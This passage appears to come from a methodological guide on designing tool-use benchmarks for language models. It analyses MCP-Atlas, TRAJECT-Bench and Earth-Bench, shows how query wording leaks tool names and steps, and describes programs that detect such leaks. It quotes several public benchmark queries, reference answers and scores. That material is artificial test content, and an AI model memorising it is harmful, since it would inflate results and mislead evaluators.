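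Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much the wording reveals. For each of 150 tasks, a search program compared the query with the names and descriptions of all 1,168 tools in the catalogue and returned the eight closest matches. For 48% of the tasks, those eight included a suitable tool for every checkpoint, so the program could find the tools from the query's wording without any planning. Some resemblance is unavoidable, but an author could run the same search on two drafts of a query and keep the one that matches its tools less closely, provided that it still contains everything the user has to supply.

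With only those eight tools, the four models scored 16 to 23 points lower than in the normal set-up, mostly because a necessary tool was missing. One of them, MiniMax-M3, was also tested with all 1,168 tools available, and its score fell only 8 points, from 44% to 36%. Finding the right tools was therefore a smaller obstacle for this model than the rest of the task, at least when the queries' wording is this close to the tools' own.

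## MCP-Atlas: expert prompts with a review for leaked names

MCP-Bench and DynamicMCPBench used language models to word their queries. For MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues at Scale AI had experts write all 1,000 tasks. A second reviewer then checked each query for tool and server names, which MCP-Bench's human inspectors were not instructed to do. Each query is a single message, so the model can't ask the user questions.

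### How the experts wrote the tasks

The tasks use 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools for searching the web, reading maps, querying databases, handling files, looking up share prices and running code. Each task offers the model 6 to 37 tools, of which it needs 2 to 8, and 98.6% of the tasks need at least two servers. Most of the distractors, the tools a task doesn't need, come from the same servers as the needed tools, so the model must also choose the right tools within each server. Where a server holds a user's own data, such as notes or a calendar, the team filled it with fixed content so the answers wouldn't change.

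Query writers worked from templates that state a goal but not where the information comes from. A query could not name a server or tool, or contain obvious hints at parameters, such as keywords in quotation marks. It had to require several tool calls, have exactly one correct answer, and be impossible to answer from a model's own knowledge. About a third of the tasks have branches, where one result determines what the model should do next. For example, the model may need to use a second search engine if the first finds too little.

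At first, query writers chose the servers themselves. As the collection grew, the team assigned them servers that few tasks used, and they had to write a query that would naturally call for at least one of those servers. This brings back some of the artificiality of starting from a list of tools. One public query opens with an interest in "connections between cultural history and medical research timelines". Its reference answer includes who wrote the novel *The Sins of the Wolf*, the year she died, and details of a medical study. Hardly anyone would need all three, but a forced combination like this can still test planning well, because the model has to identify the novelist before it can look up when she died.

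### Five checks, one of them for names

Each draft must first satisfy a checklist of the rules above. A domain expert then reviews it for correctness, solvability and compliance with the guidelines. A second reviewer checks that the query sounds natural and doesn't leak a tool's name. After that, language models check that the list of required facts is complete and that the recorded tool calls return results consistent with those facts. Finally, people review a random sample of tasks again to find systematic problems.

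It makes sense to have someone other than the author search for leaks. An author who has just worked out a solution knows which tools it uses and can easily overlook a word that points to one of them. Authors also have a reason to leave hints, since their query has to lead models to particular servers.

The review's weakness is its checklist, which bans "explicit server or tool names", most of which a program could find. A person is more useful for noticing when an ordinary phrase fits only one of the available tools, but the published rules don't cover such phrases, apart from banning obvious parameter hints. Reviewers may have had fuller instructions, because the complete authoring manual is not public. Bandi and colleagues also don't report how many queries failed the review, so readers can't tell how often experts leak a name after being told not to.

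The published rules don't ban listing the steps either. Scale AI's leaderboard page illustrates a typical task with a request to "look up" Microsoft's IPO price, "find" the same price for Apple, Amazon and Google, and "then calculate" which was lowest and what percentage below the highest it was. This names no server, but it lays out the whole plan, like query (b) in the umbrella example. An author could instead ask, "Which of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google went public at the lowest share price, and what percentage below the highest was it?" This invented version has the same answer but leaves the model to work out what to look up.

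### Clues in the worked task

In the paper's example task, a user is comparing advertising research with the company's own campaigns. The user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, plus the date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign from 2015 to 2023. The task requires three of the 15 tools available to the model. `arxiv_search_papers` finds the paper, `notion_API-post-search` finds the advertising database in Notion, and `notion_API-post-database-query` reads the campaigns from it.

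The query passes a search for "arXiv" and "Notion". Reading it phrase by phrase turns up more:

| Phrase in the query | What it points to |
|---|---|
| "papers" and "abstract" | `arxiv_search_papers`, the only tool made for finding papers |
| "our own online database" | Notion, the only server with "database" in its tools' names |
| "engagement rate" | a column called EngagementRate |
| "locality" | a column called TargetLocation |
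| (none) | the search for the right database before reading it |

A user who wants a paper will naturally call it a paper, so rewording wouldn't help much with the first clue. It would help more to add closer distractors, such as the tools from the benchmark's existing PubMed server, so that the model has a real choice.

The clue about the database is easier to remove, because the user could ask about "our own campaigns" instead. The data might then be in Notion, Slack or a server called memory, which stores a graph of facts. The model could still solve the query, because it can search all three.

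The column names are a smaller concern. They appear only after a model has found the database, and "locality" differs enough from TargetLocation that the model has to infer that they match.

Even with these clues, GLM-4.5 failed the task. It found the abstract and then looked for the campaigns on the memory server, which held only information about a construction company. It told the user it couldn't find the campaign data, without trying Notion.

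The paper comes before the campaigns in the query, as it does in the reference tool chain. This matching order reveals nothing useful, because neither half depends on the other. The only dependency is that the second Notion call needs an identifier that the first returns. The task therefore tests tool choice and persistence better than it tests planning.

### Clues in other public queries

Half of the tasks are public, and some of their queries contain similar clues. One asks how many years passed between the "domain registration date" of the official website of the shooter game AssaultCube and the creation of the game's repository. The tools include `whois_whois_domain` and `github_get_repository`, so the query contains a word from each tool's name without naming either server.

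More natural wording would make this query less precise. If the user asked how old the website was, a model could reasonably use the date of the first page instead of the domain registration. Hiding GitHub's name may already have made the query ambiguous. The reference answer of seven years, from 2006 to 2013, refers to the GitHub repository. But a game that had a website in 2006 may well have kept its code somewhere else before 2013, in which case "the repository" could mean an older one. Since the answer depends on the source, it would be better to name GitHub and accept the leak, or to ask about something else.

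In another query, the user wants a cancer study's title translated into Spanish and writes "Translate only the title". One of the tools is `lara-translate_translate`, so the query contains the tool's full name except for the server prefix. A reviewer could reasonably accept this, because avoiding such a common word would sound strange. The tool is also hardly necessary, since most current models can translate a title themselves.

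A query about product trends hides its steps much better. The user asks which type of product led the sales data in "the cloud database" in the month when SpaceX launched its first car into space, and then which vehicle of that type sold best worldwide that year. "Cloud database" hints at the online database service Airtable, but the query doesn't give the month. The model has to find or remember that the launch was in February 2018 before it can look up the sales data, and it needs the result, "Electric", before it can search for the best-selling vehicle.

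### Scoring the facts in the answer

Bandi and colleagues score each answer against a list of claims, which are separate facts that a correct answer must contain. The score does not depend on whether the model's calls match the reference tool chain. The average task has 4.7 claims. A judge model compares the final answer with one claim at a time and gives 1 point if the fact is there and correct, 0.5 if it is partly there, and 0 otherwise. The average of these points is the task's coverage, and 0.75 or higher is a pass. The advertising task has five claims, two about the paper and three about the campaigns, so GLM-4.5's coverage was 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. GPT-5's answer contained all five, for a coverage of 1.0.

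Matching a model's tool calls against the recorded solution would penalize it for finding the SpaceX launch date with Brave or DuckDuckGo instead of Exa, the search engine used in that solution. Scoring by claims also suits queries that don't name tools. A grader can fairly check whether the model used Exa only if the user asked for it, so when a query asks only for facts, the grader can fairly require only those facts. Scoring by claims works for MCP-Atlas partly because every task asks for information. Bandi and colleagues left out tasks that send messages or change files, which would require checking what the model did as well as what it wrote.

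Claims can still cover more than the user requested. In the advertising task, the user asks for one campaign, "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate", but three campaigns tie at 15%. The claims include the tie and the dates and localities of all three. A model that gave the abstract and one of the winning campaigns would probably get full points for the first two claims, none for the tie and half for each of the other two. It would fail with a coverage of 0.6, even though it had found the right tools and answered the question as asked. In the AssaultCube task, the user asks only for a difference in years, but two of the three claims give the years themselves. Under a strict judge, the correct answer "seven years" would score 0.33. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that short answers may score differently from long ones. An author can prevent most such cases by comparing each claim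 with the query, as with the explicit tasks in MCP-Bench.

Because the claims come from tool results, they can also contain a tool's mistakes. In one public task, the user plans to visit a museum after brunch, and the reference answer gives the walking time from a donut shop to the museum as 687.3 minutes, or more than 11 hours. The mapping tool probably chose the wrong branch of the shop or calculated the route badly. A model that replaced this figure with a more plausible one would lose credit for that claim.

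A more basic limitation of MCP-Atlas as a test of planning is that a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have remembered some of the facts, or tried one tool after another until something worked. The current rules allow 100 calls per task, and Bandi and colleagues concede that a model could find the right tools by brute force. They define two measures that would help, the share of a model's calls that went to needed tools and the share of needed tools that it used at least once. The public release includes neither result, but an author who wants to study tool choice should report both next to the pass rate.

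The judge seems reasonably reliable. In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority of three annotators 78% of the time on a sample of 100 tasks. The 2026 version compares three newer judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's highest and lowest pass rates across the three judges were 3.2 points apart on average, and all three judges ranked the same model first.

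### Scores from 2025 to October 2026

Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reports that GPT-5 scored 44.5% when the benchmark launched in September 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.5 led a later list with 62.3%. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Meta's Muse Spark has the highest score, 82.2%. By late October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's leaderboard with 88.1%, a result that the news report *Meta Sparks A Price War* had mentioned in July. Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

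Part of the rise comes from changes to the scoring. In April 2026, Scale AI introduced a better judge, gave models another chance after temporary tool errors, and replaced a 20-turn limit with the 100-call limit. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8% under the new rules. Models also do somewhat better on the public tasks than on the private ones. The 20 models in the 2026 paper averaged 68.2% on the public half and 65.4% overall, so someone who can run only the public half should expect a slightly higher score than on the full set.

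### Why models failed, and how hard tool choice still is

Those 20 models made 20,000 attempts and failed about 6,900 of them. Bandi and colleagues had a model read each failed attempt and choose one main cause from a list of 11. Four of the causes bear most directly on tool choice and planning:

| Main cause | Share of failures | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping before the task was complete | 18.7% | 6.5% |
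| Misunderstanding the task | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Answering without calling any tool | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| Choosing a tool that couldn't do the job | 9.0% | 3.1% |

The remaining failures include wrong arguments, misread results, invented facts and ignored conditions. On these figures, choosing a wrong tool causes fairly few of the failures, even though the queries don't name the tools, and stopping early causes twice as many.

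How often models fail by not calling any tool varies widely. These cases make up 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures, which is about 220 tasks and roughly three in ten of all such failures in the study. Scale AI ran the models without a system prompt to shape their behavior, so o3 Pro had no instruction to look things up instead of relying on memory. Such an instruction might have prevented many of these failures, and if so, they are weak evidence of whether the model could have chosen the right tools. In the first version of the paper, which tested 13 mostly older models, an average of 36.0% of failures involved no tool call. The categories have changed since, so figures from the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the newer models seem much more likely to use tools.

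The share for wrong tools is probably too low, because choosing a wrong tool and stopping early are hard to tell apart. GLM-4.5's failure on the advertising task fits both definitions. The model searched the memory server, which could not supply the campaign data, although Notion was available, and it gave up with half the task undone. The first version of the paper classifies this failure as incorrect tool selection. The judge's newer instructions explain how to separate several pairs of similar causes, but not this pair. If every case of early stopping were a failure to find the right tool, the share for wrong tools would rise from 9.0% to 27.7%. The true figure is likely in between, since a model can also stop early after choosing every tool correctly.

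Even at the higher figure, tool choice would be a small problem for the strongest models. Muse Spark failed 17.8% of the tasks. If its failures had the same mix of causes as the average model's, it would have failed 1.6% to 4.9% of all tasks by choosing the wrong tool.

This may be because strong models are good at choosing among 15 or so tools, even when some are similar and the query names none. Or the choice may be easy because queries contain words like "repository" and "online database", which pass a review for names. The pass rates and the failure analysis fit both explanations.

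Running the same queries with different distractors would help to separate them, but Bandi and colleagues left such experiments to future work. An author could start by offering only the needed tools. If scores barely rose, the current distractors would be causing little trouble. The author could then add closer distractors, such as a second paper search in the advertising task, and run each query both as written and with its clues removed. If models did well with the close distractors only when the clues were present, the wording would be helping them choose the right tools.

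## TRAJECT-Bench: an easy and a hard query for the same tool sequence

TRAJECT-Bench, which He and colleagues first released in October 2025, compares an easy and a hard query for the same set of tool calls. They fixed the tool calls first, then had a language model write both queries. The easy query, which they call "simple", asks for each result directly. The hard query only implies what the user wants.

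A model gets the same tools for both queries, and the scoring uses the same reference calls. If the model does worse on the hard query, neither the tools nor the number of calls can be the reason. Comparing scores from different benchmarks can't isolate the effect of wording, because GTA and ToolComp, for example, also differ in their tools, subjects and scoring.

### Two thousand pairs, all without a fixed order

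TRAJECT-Bench has 1,228 tools in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. They come from RapidAPI, the API marketplace that ToolBench also uses. He et al. ran every tool, dropped the broken ones, rewrote vague descriptions, and removed duplicates so that each request would have one right tool.

The tool calls are either parallel or sequential. In a parallel set, no call depends on another's result, so the order doesn't matter. A language model proposed these sets, usually with three to ten or more tools, for common tasks such as finding a hotel. In a sequential chain, later calls depend on earlier results. The researchers wrote the chains by hand, and a model filled in the details and wrote the query.

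TRAJECT-Bench has 2,000 easy and 2,000 hard queries for parallel tool sets, and 1,870 queries for sequential chains. Only the parallel sets have both easy and hard versions. Comparing them can therefore measure the effect of hiding the tools and parameters, but not the effect of hiding the order of dependent steps, which is the larger part of planning.

The one sequential query that the paper prints in full also requires little planning. The user asks the model to find Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You" on SoundCloud, get its metadata, and then download the lyrics. The query includes the track's ID number, which the second call returns, so a model could go straight to the lyrics. Claude 4 chose exactly the right tools for 81.9% of the sequential queries and 84.6% of the easy parallel ones. If most of the sequential queries list their steps like this, the small gap shows only that the model can follow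 steps in the order the user gives them.

A language model wrote several candidates for each of the paired queries, and an automatic process chose the one that best matched the tool calls and refined it. People then checked that the query mentioned or implied every tool and parameter, and made minor edits to a very small fraction of the queries. This check is meant to catch missing facts, but it has no rule against leaks, even in a hard query. Like GTA's annotators, the inspectors could see the solution, which makes vagueness easy to miss.

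### What changes between the two versions

In one pair from the travel domain, the user wants three pieces of information:

| Tool | Easy query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| Priceline hotel reviews | "Hotel reviews from Priceline.com" | "recent guest feedback from a major U.S. hotel aggregator" |
| Booking.com languages | "which languages Booking.com supports" | the languages of "the leading global booking portal" |
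| List of cities with cost-of-living data | "the city list for cost of living comparisons" | "a short list of major cities" to compare |

The hard query hides the brand names, but it is also longer, with 68 words instead of 24, and adds requests, such as a summary of the pros and cons of central hotels. It is also less precise, because Priceline is not the only major hotel site in the United States, and the benchmark has tools for Hotels.com too. A model could choose a different site, follow the request correctly, and still fail.

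Both versions also fail to specify the hotel, although the reference call requests reviews of hotel 700022612. A model could match that call only by guessing or by copying a default value from the tool's definition. When the researchers ran the call, it returned an error because there were no reviews. Since both versions omit the hotel, the omission probably lowers both scores more than it changes the difference between them.

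In a shopping pair, the hard query sets a different task from the easy one. The easy query asks for the search suggestions that the retailers Wayfair and Asos show for "red office chair" and "bikini top", plus a list of Asos's categories. The hard query still names both retailers, but the user is moving house on a tight budget and wants to know what is trending and which items are better value. The reference calls are the same for both queries and return no prices, so a model that sensibly looked for products and prices would fail.

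TRAJECT-Bench gives a better example when it defines the two versions. The easy query asks the model to sort hotels by review score, and the hard one asks for "hotels with good record". The hard query leaves the sorting parameter implicit but keeps the user's goal.

### Scores on both versions

In the main test, each model received a query together with all the tools from its domain, between 70 and 258 of them. It had to list all its calls in one reply, without seeing any results. The table gives the score on the easy queries, then on the hard ones, in percent:

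| Model | Exactly the right tools | Correct arguments | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 → 44.2 | 83.5 → 78.5 | 91.1 → 49.8 |
| Claude 4 | 84.6 → 44.5 | 83.9 → 79.4 | 90.5 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4 → 44.0 | 80.9 → 79.6 | 89.8 → 47.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3 → 43.9 | 82.9 → 75.7 | 88.9 → 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 82.3 → 37.6 | 82.4 → 72.6 | 86.3 → 47.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 → 15.5 | 81.9 → 62.6 | 83.4 → 38.0 |
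| Kimi K2 | 81.5 → 32.1 | 87.2 → 77.2 | 90.2 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 → 21.6 | 78.4 → 66.6 | 78.2 → 26.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 → 13.5 | 70.6 → 60.3 | 71.4 → 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.2 → 17.4 | 71.5 → 67.1 | 72.6 → 38.7 |

Claude 4, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 40.1 points lower in tool choice on the hard queries, a loss of 47% of its score on the easy ones. Claude 3.7, one of the weakest, lost 54.1 points, or 80%. Their final-answer scores fell by 38.8 and 46.8 points, respectively. With 2,000 pairs, the margin of error on each drop is at most about three points if the pairs are independent, so chance can't explain the drops.

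The hard queries also separate models that would seem almost equally good on a benchmark with only explicit queries. GPT-5 mini was 2.9 points behind Claude 4 in tool choice on the easy queries, but 29 points behind on the hard ones.

The tool-choice score counts one missing or extra tool as a failure. On the hard queries, models on average chose exactly the right tools 31.4% of the time but found 61.9% of the tools they needed. GPT-5 mini answered hard queries correctly more than twice as often as it chose exactly the right tools for them. It may have made harmless extra calls, used other tools that worked, or answered some queries from its training.

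Claude 4's failures also differ between the two versions. On the easy queries, it found 85.5% of the needed tools and chose the exact set 84.6% of the time. These figures are so close that in the easy queries it failed, it must have found only about 6% of the right tools on average. Missing nearly every tool in an explicit request suggests badly formatted replies or faulty test items. In the hard queries it failed, it found about 40% of the tools, so it was often partly right.

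Argument accuracy fell by only about eight points on average. The score must leave out the tools the models missed, because on the hard queries its average (72.0%) is higher than the share of needed tools they found. The tools they did find were probably the ones with the clearest clues, whose arguments may have been clearer too. The small drop therefore doesn't show that hints about arguments matter less.

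### How models failed

He and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, without reporting how common each one is:

- Confusing similar tools. Asked for "recent air pollution", a model chose current data, but the reference tool returns historical data.
- Ignoring parameters. Asked for airports in France, a model chose a tool that returns all airports and has no setting for the country.
- Making unnecessary calls. A user wanted hotel and airport information for Zurich and Geneva, and a model also called a Swiss railway tool.
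- Misreading an indirect request. A user wanted "somewhere that past guests have loved", and a model searched for a location by name instead of sorting hotels by their reviews.

Only the last kind of mistake depends on indirect wording. The first two examples come from fairly explicit requests, so those mistakes can't explain the drop by themselves unless hard queries make them more common. The air pollution example may not be the model's mistake, since "recent" could reasonably include the present.

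### Finding the tools with a search program

A model can't always be given every tool at once, so many systems use a retriever, a program that searches the tool descriptions and passes on the closest matches. TRAJECT-Bench tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 with only 20 retrieved tools. On the easy queries, three different retrievers found 91% to 95% of the needed tools in the right domain, and Claude 4 scored about the same as with the full list, or slightly better. On the hard queries, the retrievers found only about 58%, and Claude 4's score for exact tool choice fell from 44.5% to about 3%.

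Most of that collapse comes from the retriever, because a model can't choose a tool that the retriever doesn't return. If a retriever found each tool independently with 58% probability, it would find every tool for a three-tool task about 20% of the time and for a five-tool task about 7% of the time. A low score in this set-up therefore shows little about the model's own ability to infer tools.

Two of the retrievers were general-purpose text-matching models. The ToolSense experiment showed that such a model can handle short, natural phrasing. TRAJECT-Bench's hard queries probably cause trouble because they remove useful words and add irrelevant ones.

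Claude 4 recovered when the search ran again before each step. In a set-up where the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, it chose exactly the right tools for 3.1% of hard queries with a single search at the start and 47.2% with repeated searches, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached when given all the domain's tools. The model could apparently work out what it needed, even though the user's words were a poor search query.

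Two later papers on tool search fit this explanation. In *Beyond Single-Shot*, Fang and Glass (2026) attribute failures on complex requests partly to the gap between abstract goals and technical documentation. Their system breaks a request into smaller tasks and writes a separate search query for each. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) finds that, on ToolBench's catalogue of 46,984 functions, searching with the user's own words works better when the task needs one tool, because proper nouns in the query match the tool directly. When the task needs several tools, it works better to have a model first describe the ones it expects to need.

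### Hidden tools, extra text or missing facts

The easy and hard queries share the same tools, reference calls and number of calls, so none of these can explain a difference in score. But the hard travel query does more than leave out the tool names. It is also longer, makes new requests and no longer identifies one hotel site, and any of these changes could lower the score.

Missing information alone can have a large effect, as LHAW's shortened tasks showed. *HitMem* (2026), a paper on robot memory, also reports that success fell markedly when task descriptions were vague, and attributes the drop to the loss of critical information.

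The scores suggest that many of TRAJECT-Bench's hard queries may not contain enough information to identify the right tools. Four strong models from four companies chose exactly the right tools for between 43.9% and 44.5% of the hard queries, and changing the set-up hardly helped. Claude 4 scored 43.8% with instructions to reason step by step, 44.0% with its built-in tool calling, and 46.3% when it could see each result before continuing. Such similar scores would be unsurprising if the remaining queries didn't make the reference tools clear. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the four models failed the same queries, or by testing much stronger models. If a model from late 2026 still scored about 45%, the queries would probably be the problem.

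TRAJECT-Bench also had a model judge whether the chosen tools could solve the query. For Claude 4, this rating fell from 8.5 to 4.9 out of 10. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models chose badly, because some hard queries ask for things that even the reference calls can't provide. A careful judge would have to give the reference solution to the shopping query a low rating too.

An author can separate the effect of length from the effect of hidden tools by writing four versions of a query instead of two. Here is an invented set for the umbrella example:

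| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Find Thursday's dentist appointment in my calendar, convert its address to coordinates and get the weather forecast there." | "I've just had my suede coat cleaned, and it's a ten-minute walk from the bus. Find Thursday's dentist appointment in my calendar, convert its address to coordinates and get the weather forecast there." |
| Implicit | "Will I need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday?" | "I've just had my suede coat cleaned, and it's a ten-minute walk from the bus. Will I need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday?" |

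If a model does well on both explicit versions and badly on both implicit ones, the extra text isn't the problem. To check whether the implicit query is missing information, the query writer can give it and the list of tools to someone who hasn't seen the solution. If that person chooses other tools for good reasons, the writer should either make the query more precise or accept those tools as correct.

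### Earth-Bench: the same questions with and without steps

Another paired test, published a month before TRAJECT-Bench, found almost no effect on final answers. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Earth-Agent*, wrote 248 questions about satellite images and other Earth data, which take 5.4 steps on average and draw on a set of 104 tools. Each question has one version that includes guidance on the steps and one that doesn't. They tested 13 models on both:

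| Model | Correct answer, without → with guidance | Tools in the right order, without → with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0 → 62.4 | 57.7 → 61.1 |
| Seed-1.6 (largest gain in answers) | 52.5 → 59.5 | 40.7 → 46.8 |
| Mistral (largest loss in answers) | 30.0 → 22.7 | 11.8 → 20.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 43.4 → 43.3 | 35.9 → 42.6 |

Guidance improved the order of the tools for every model, but it improved the answers of only seven. Five models gave worse answers with it, and one stayed the same. Most of these changes are small for a test of this size. GPT-5's drop, for example, is about nine questions.

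Feng and colleagues suggest that guidance may make a query more complicated for advanced models. Another possible reason is that the order score measures agreement with an expert's solution, and guidance leads models towards that solution even if they could have reached the answer another way. Guidance also didn't improve GPT-5's score for matching the expert's tools and arguments, which was about 26% with or without it.

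DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 lost 0.8 and 6.1 points in answer accuracy on Earth-Bench without step guidance, and 43.1 and 45.4 points on TRAJECT-Bench with the hard wording. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but hiding the steps clearly doesn't always cause a large drop. This also makes it more plausible that TRAJECT-Bench's hard queries leave out something more important than instructions.

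### When changing the words changes little

Equal scores on two wordings don't always mean that a model understood both. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) tests robots with physical tools. GR00T N1.7, a robot control model, broke blocks of ice in 77% of attempts with the original instruction, 70% with a paraphrase, and 84% with "The weather is nice today". The task in that scene was always the same, so the model could succeed without using the instruction.

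Similarly, a model whose only software tools were a calendar, an address converter and a weather forecast might guess the umbrella errand from the tools alone. An author who finds no difference between two wordings can test for this by replacing the query with an unrelated sentence. If the model still makes the reference calls, it is inferring the task from the tools.

*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) describes an experiment that removed hints from an agent's tools but left its tasks unchanged. The agent, which repairs faulty Android projects, solved 74.0% of its tasks with normal tools and 73.5% when the tools had meaningless names. It solved 63.4% with keywords masked in the tool descriptions instead, and 64.9% with both changes. The agent evidently relied much more on the descriptions than on the names. If other models do the same, removing tool names from a query will achieve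 little if the query still borrows wording from the tool descriptions.

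## Checking a query for leaked tools and steps

Finding the leaks described so far required comparing each query with the tool list, phrase by phrase. Nobody can do that for tens of thousands of queries, and even someone who writes only fifty can overlook a familiar word. It is more practical to run lightweight programs on every query and use language models and human readers only for what the programs can't judge. All of these checks flag some harmless wording, so an author needs to know how often each one is wrong.

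### Matching names

The simplest check is to search each query for the names of tools and servers. Searching for `get_forecast` catches query (a) in the umbrella example but misses "get the weather forecast" in (b). The program should therefore split names at underscores, hyphens and capital letters, ignore case, and reduce words to their stems, so that "forecasts" and "forecasting" both count as "forecast". Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) do some of this in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, where they count `send_email`, `sendEmail` and `send-email` as one tool name.

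The search also has to catch tool names that have other words between their parts. Li and colleagues checked by hand that their queries contained no tool or server names. One of their tasks is called Create Pull Request, and a sample query for it begins "Create a new pull request in the GitHub repository". If the tool has the same name as the task, the query contains the whole name with "a new" in the middle. That would be a leak in a test of tool choice, but it does no harm in their study because all the tools on offer do the same job.

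A search for all the words in a tool's name, in any position, flags (b) because it contains "get" and "forecast". It doesn't match (b) with `geocode_address`, because (b) doesn't contain "geocode". It also misses abbreviations such as ToolBench's `matheq`, and a stemmer usually won't match "sent" with "send".

Tool names made of ordinary words cause false alarms. Users may need to say "determinant" or "translate", so a person should review each matching query instead of having it deleted automatically. A very sensitive search can create a lot of reading. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, searches for evaluation material that the agents shouldn't see, using a string search deliberately set to flag too much. The search produced 348 hits in seven tasks, and people who read them in context found no real leaks. Some agents, for example, had written "ground truth"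 about test cases they had made up. Queries are much shorter than an agent's logs and should produce fewer hits, but it still makes sense to ignore words like "get" and "list" when nothing else in the tool's name matches.

### Word overlap with the descriptions

The next check takes only a few more lines of code. For each tool, the program removes function words such as "the" and "for" from the description and calculates what share of the remaining words, called content words, appear in the query. Query (b) was "Find my dentist appointment in my calendar, convert its address to coordinates and get the weather forecast there." It gives these results:

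| Tool | Content words in the description | Found in (b) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `geocode_address` | convert, postal, address, coordinates | convert, address, coordinates | 0.75 |
| `get_forecast` | return, weather, forecast, coordinates, date | weather, forecast, coordinates | 0.60 |
| `convert_currency` | convert, amount, currencies | convert | 0.33 |
| `list_calendar_events` | list, calendar, events, date | calendar | 0.25 |
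| `search_flights` | search, flights, two, airports | none | 0 |
| `send_message` | send, text, message, contact | none | 0 |

Two of the three needed tools rank in the top three. The calendar tool ranks below the distractor `convert_currency`, whose description is so short that one shared word gives it a score of one third. The ranking alone is weak evidence, because three tools picked at random from these six would include at least two needed ones half the time. The individual scores are stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain why "convert", "address" and "coordinates" all appear in one short clause unless the writer had read the description.

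The order of the shared words can also reveal the order of the tools in the reference chain, as it does in (b). With three tools, the two orders match by chance one time in six, so a match in one query proves little. If the orders match in most of a benchmark's queries, the writer was probably looking at the chains.

Query (c), "Will I need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday?", scores zero for all six tools. A zero score is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that a query is free of leaks. The version that begins "Look up where I have to be for the dentist on Thursday, then pin down the spot" also scores zero for every tool, even though it lists the whole plan. The check misses synonyms too, such as "illustration" for image generation in the m&m's query.

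A query can also score high without leaking a tool. "Send Anna a text message saying I'll be late" contains three of the four content words in the description of `send_message`, so it scores 0.75, the same as geocoding in (b). But sending a message is the user's goal, and there is hardly another way to ask for it. The user in (b) is wondering about an umbrella and has no use for coordinates. For each shared word, the author should ask whether it belongs to the user's goal or to a step toward it. Words that also appear in a close distractor's description matter less, because they don't show which of the two tools to use.

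The right threshold for overlap depends on the formula used to measure it. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is usually twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the texts. Queries in the paper's benchmark, ToolRet, average 0.06 against the tools they need, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 in four ordinary document-search benchmarks. The paper suggests calling an overlap below 0.05 low and one of 0.2 or more high.

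Those bands would mislead an author in the umbrella example. If the program keeps function words, (c) scores 2 × 1 ÷ (13 + 9) = 0.09 against the forecast tool. That counts as medium, although the only word the two texts share is "the". Long documentation can make scores misleadingly low. ToolRet's average query has 47 tokens (words or parts of words) and its average tool document has 175, so a query of that length copied word for word from the documentation would score only 0.42. An author should choose a threshold after reading a few dozen of their own queries next to their scores.

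### Ranking every tool by its similarity to the query

A ranking check searches the tool descriptions using the query and looks at how high the needed tools rank. BM25, the word-matching method that STUN-Bench tested on ToolBench's queries, gives more weight to words that few descriptions contain and adjusts for a description's length. In (b), "convert" is in two of the six descriptions and "calendar" in only one, so the calendar tool now scores 1.5 and the currency converter 1.2. The forecast tool scores 3.7 and geocoding 3.6, so all three needed tools rank at the top. A random ranking would put them there one time in 20.

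These figures use k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, the settings from *LIBRA* (2026), a paper on building tool libraries. The paper's rule for separating words is unsuitable for this check because it treats an underscore as part of a word. Under that rule, query (a) would share no words with the description of `list_calendar_events`, even though the query contains the tool's full name.

An embedding model ranks tools by meaning, so it may connect "wet" with "weather". *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that BM25 was as good at finding tools as some small embedding models, but that the best embedding model was up to 20% better at placing a correct tool near the top. Both methods are worth running. If both rank a tool highly, the query may contain words copied from the tool's description. If only the embedding model does, the query may paraphrase the description or simply have a clear goal.

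ToolRet tested simple rankers, which do no planning, on 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools from more than 30 datasets. Averaged over its three types of tool, BM25 put every needed tool in its top ten for 22% of the tasks, and the best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, did so for 32%. The true figures are probably higher, because the merged collection contains tools that do similar jobs and ToolRet counts only the one from the original dataset as correct.

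In a second experiment on ToolRet, GPT-4o saw each query with its correct tools and wrote a short instruction describing what to look for, such as tools that "process audio inputs to produce accurate textual transcriptions". With these instructions added to the queries, BM25 found every needed tool for 39% of the tasks instead of 22%. For tools in the form of code functions, the share it placed in the top ten rose from 28% to 56%. The researchers added the instructions to help the search, but a leaky query contains much the same kind of text, which clearly affects the ranking check.

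Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrieval Bridge*, did the reverse. GPT-4o received ToolBench queries with their tools and rewrote them in everyday language, removing references to the tools. The researchers then ranked the tools using both versions. The table gives a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the needed tools are closer to the top, first for the original queries and then for the rewritten ones:

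| Ranker | One tool | Several tools, same category | Several tools, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.6 → 13.0 | 18.7 → 9.3 | 26.2 → 14.8 |
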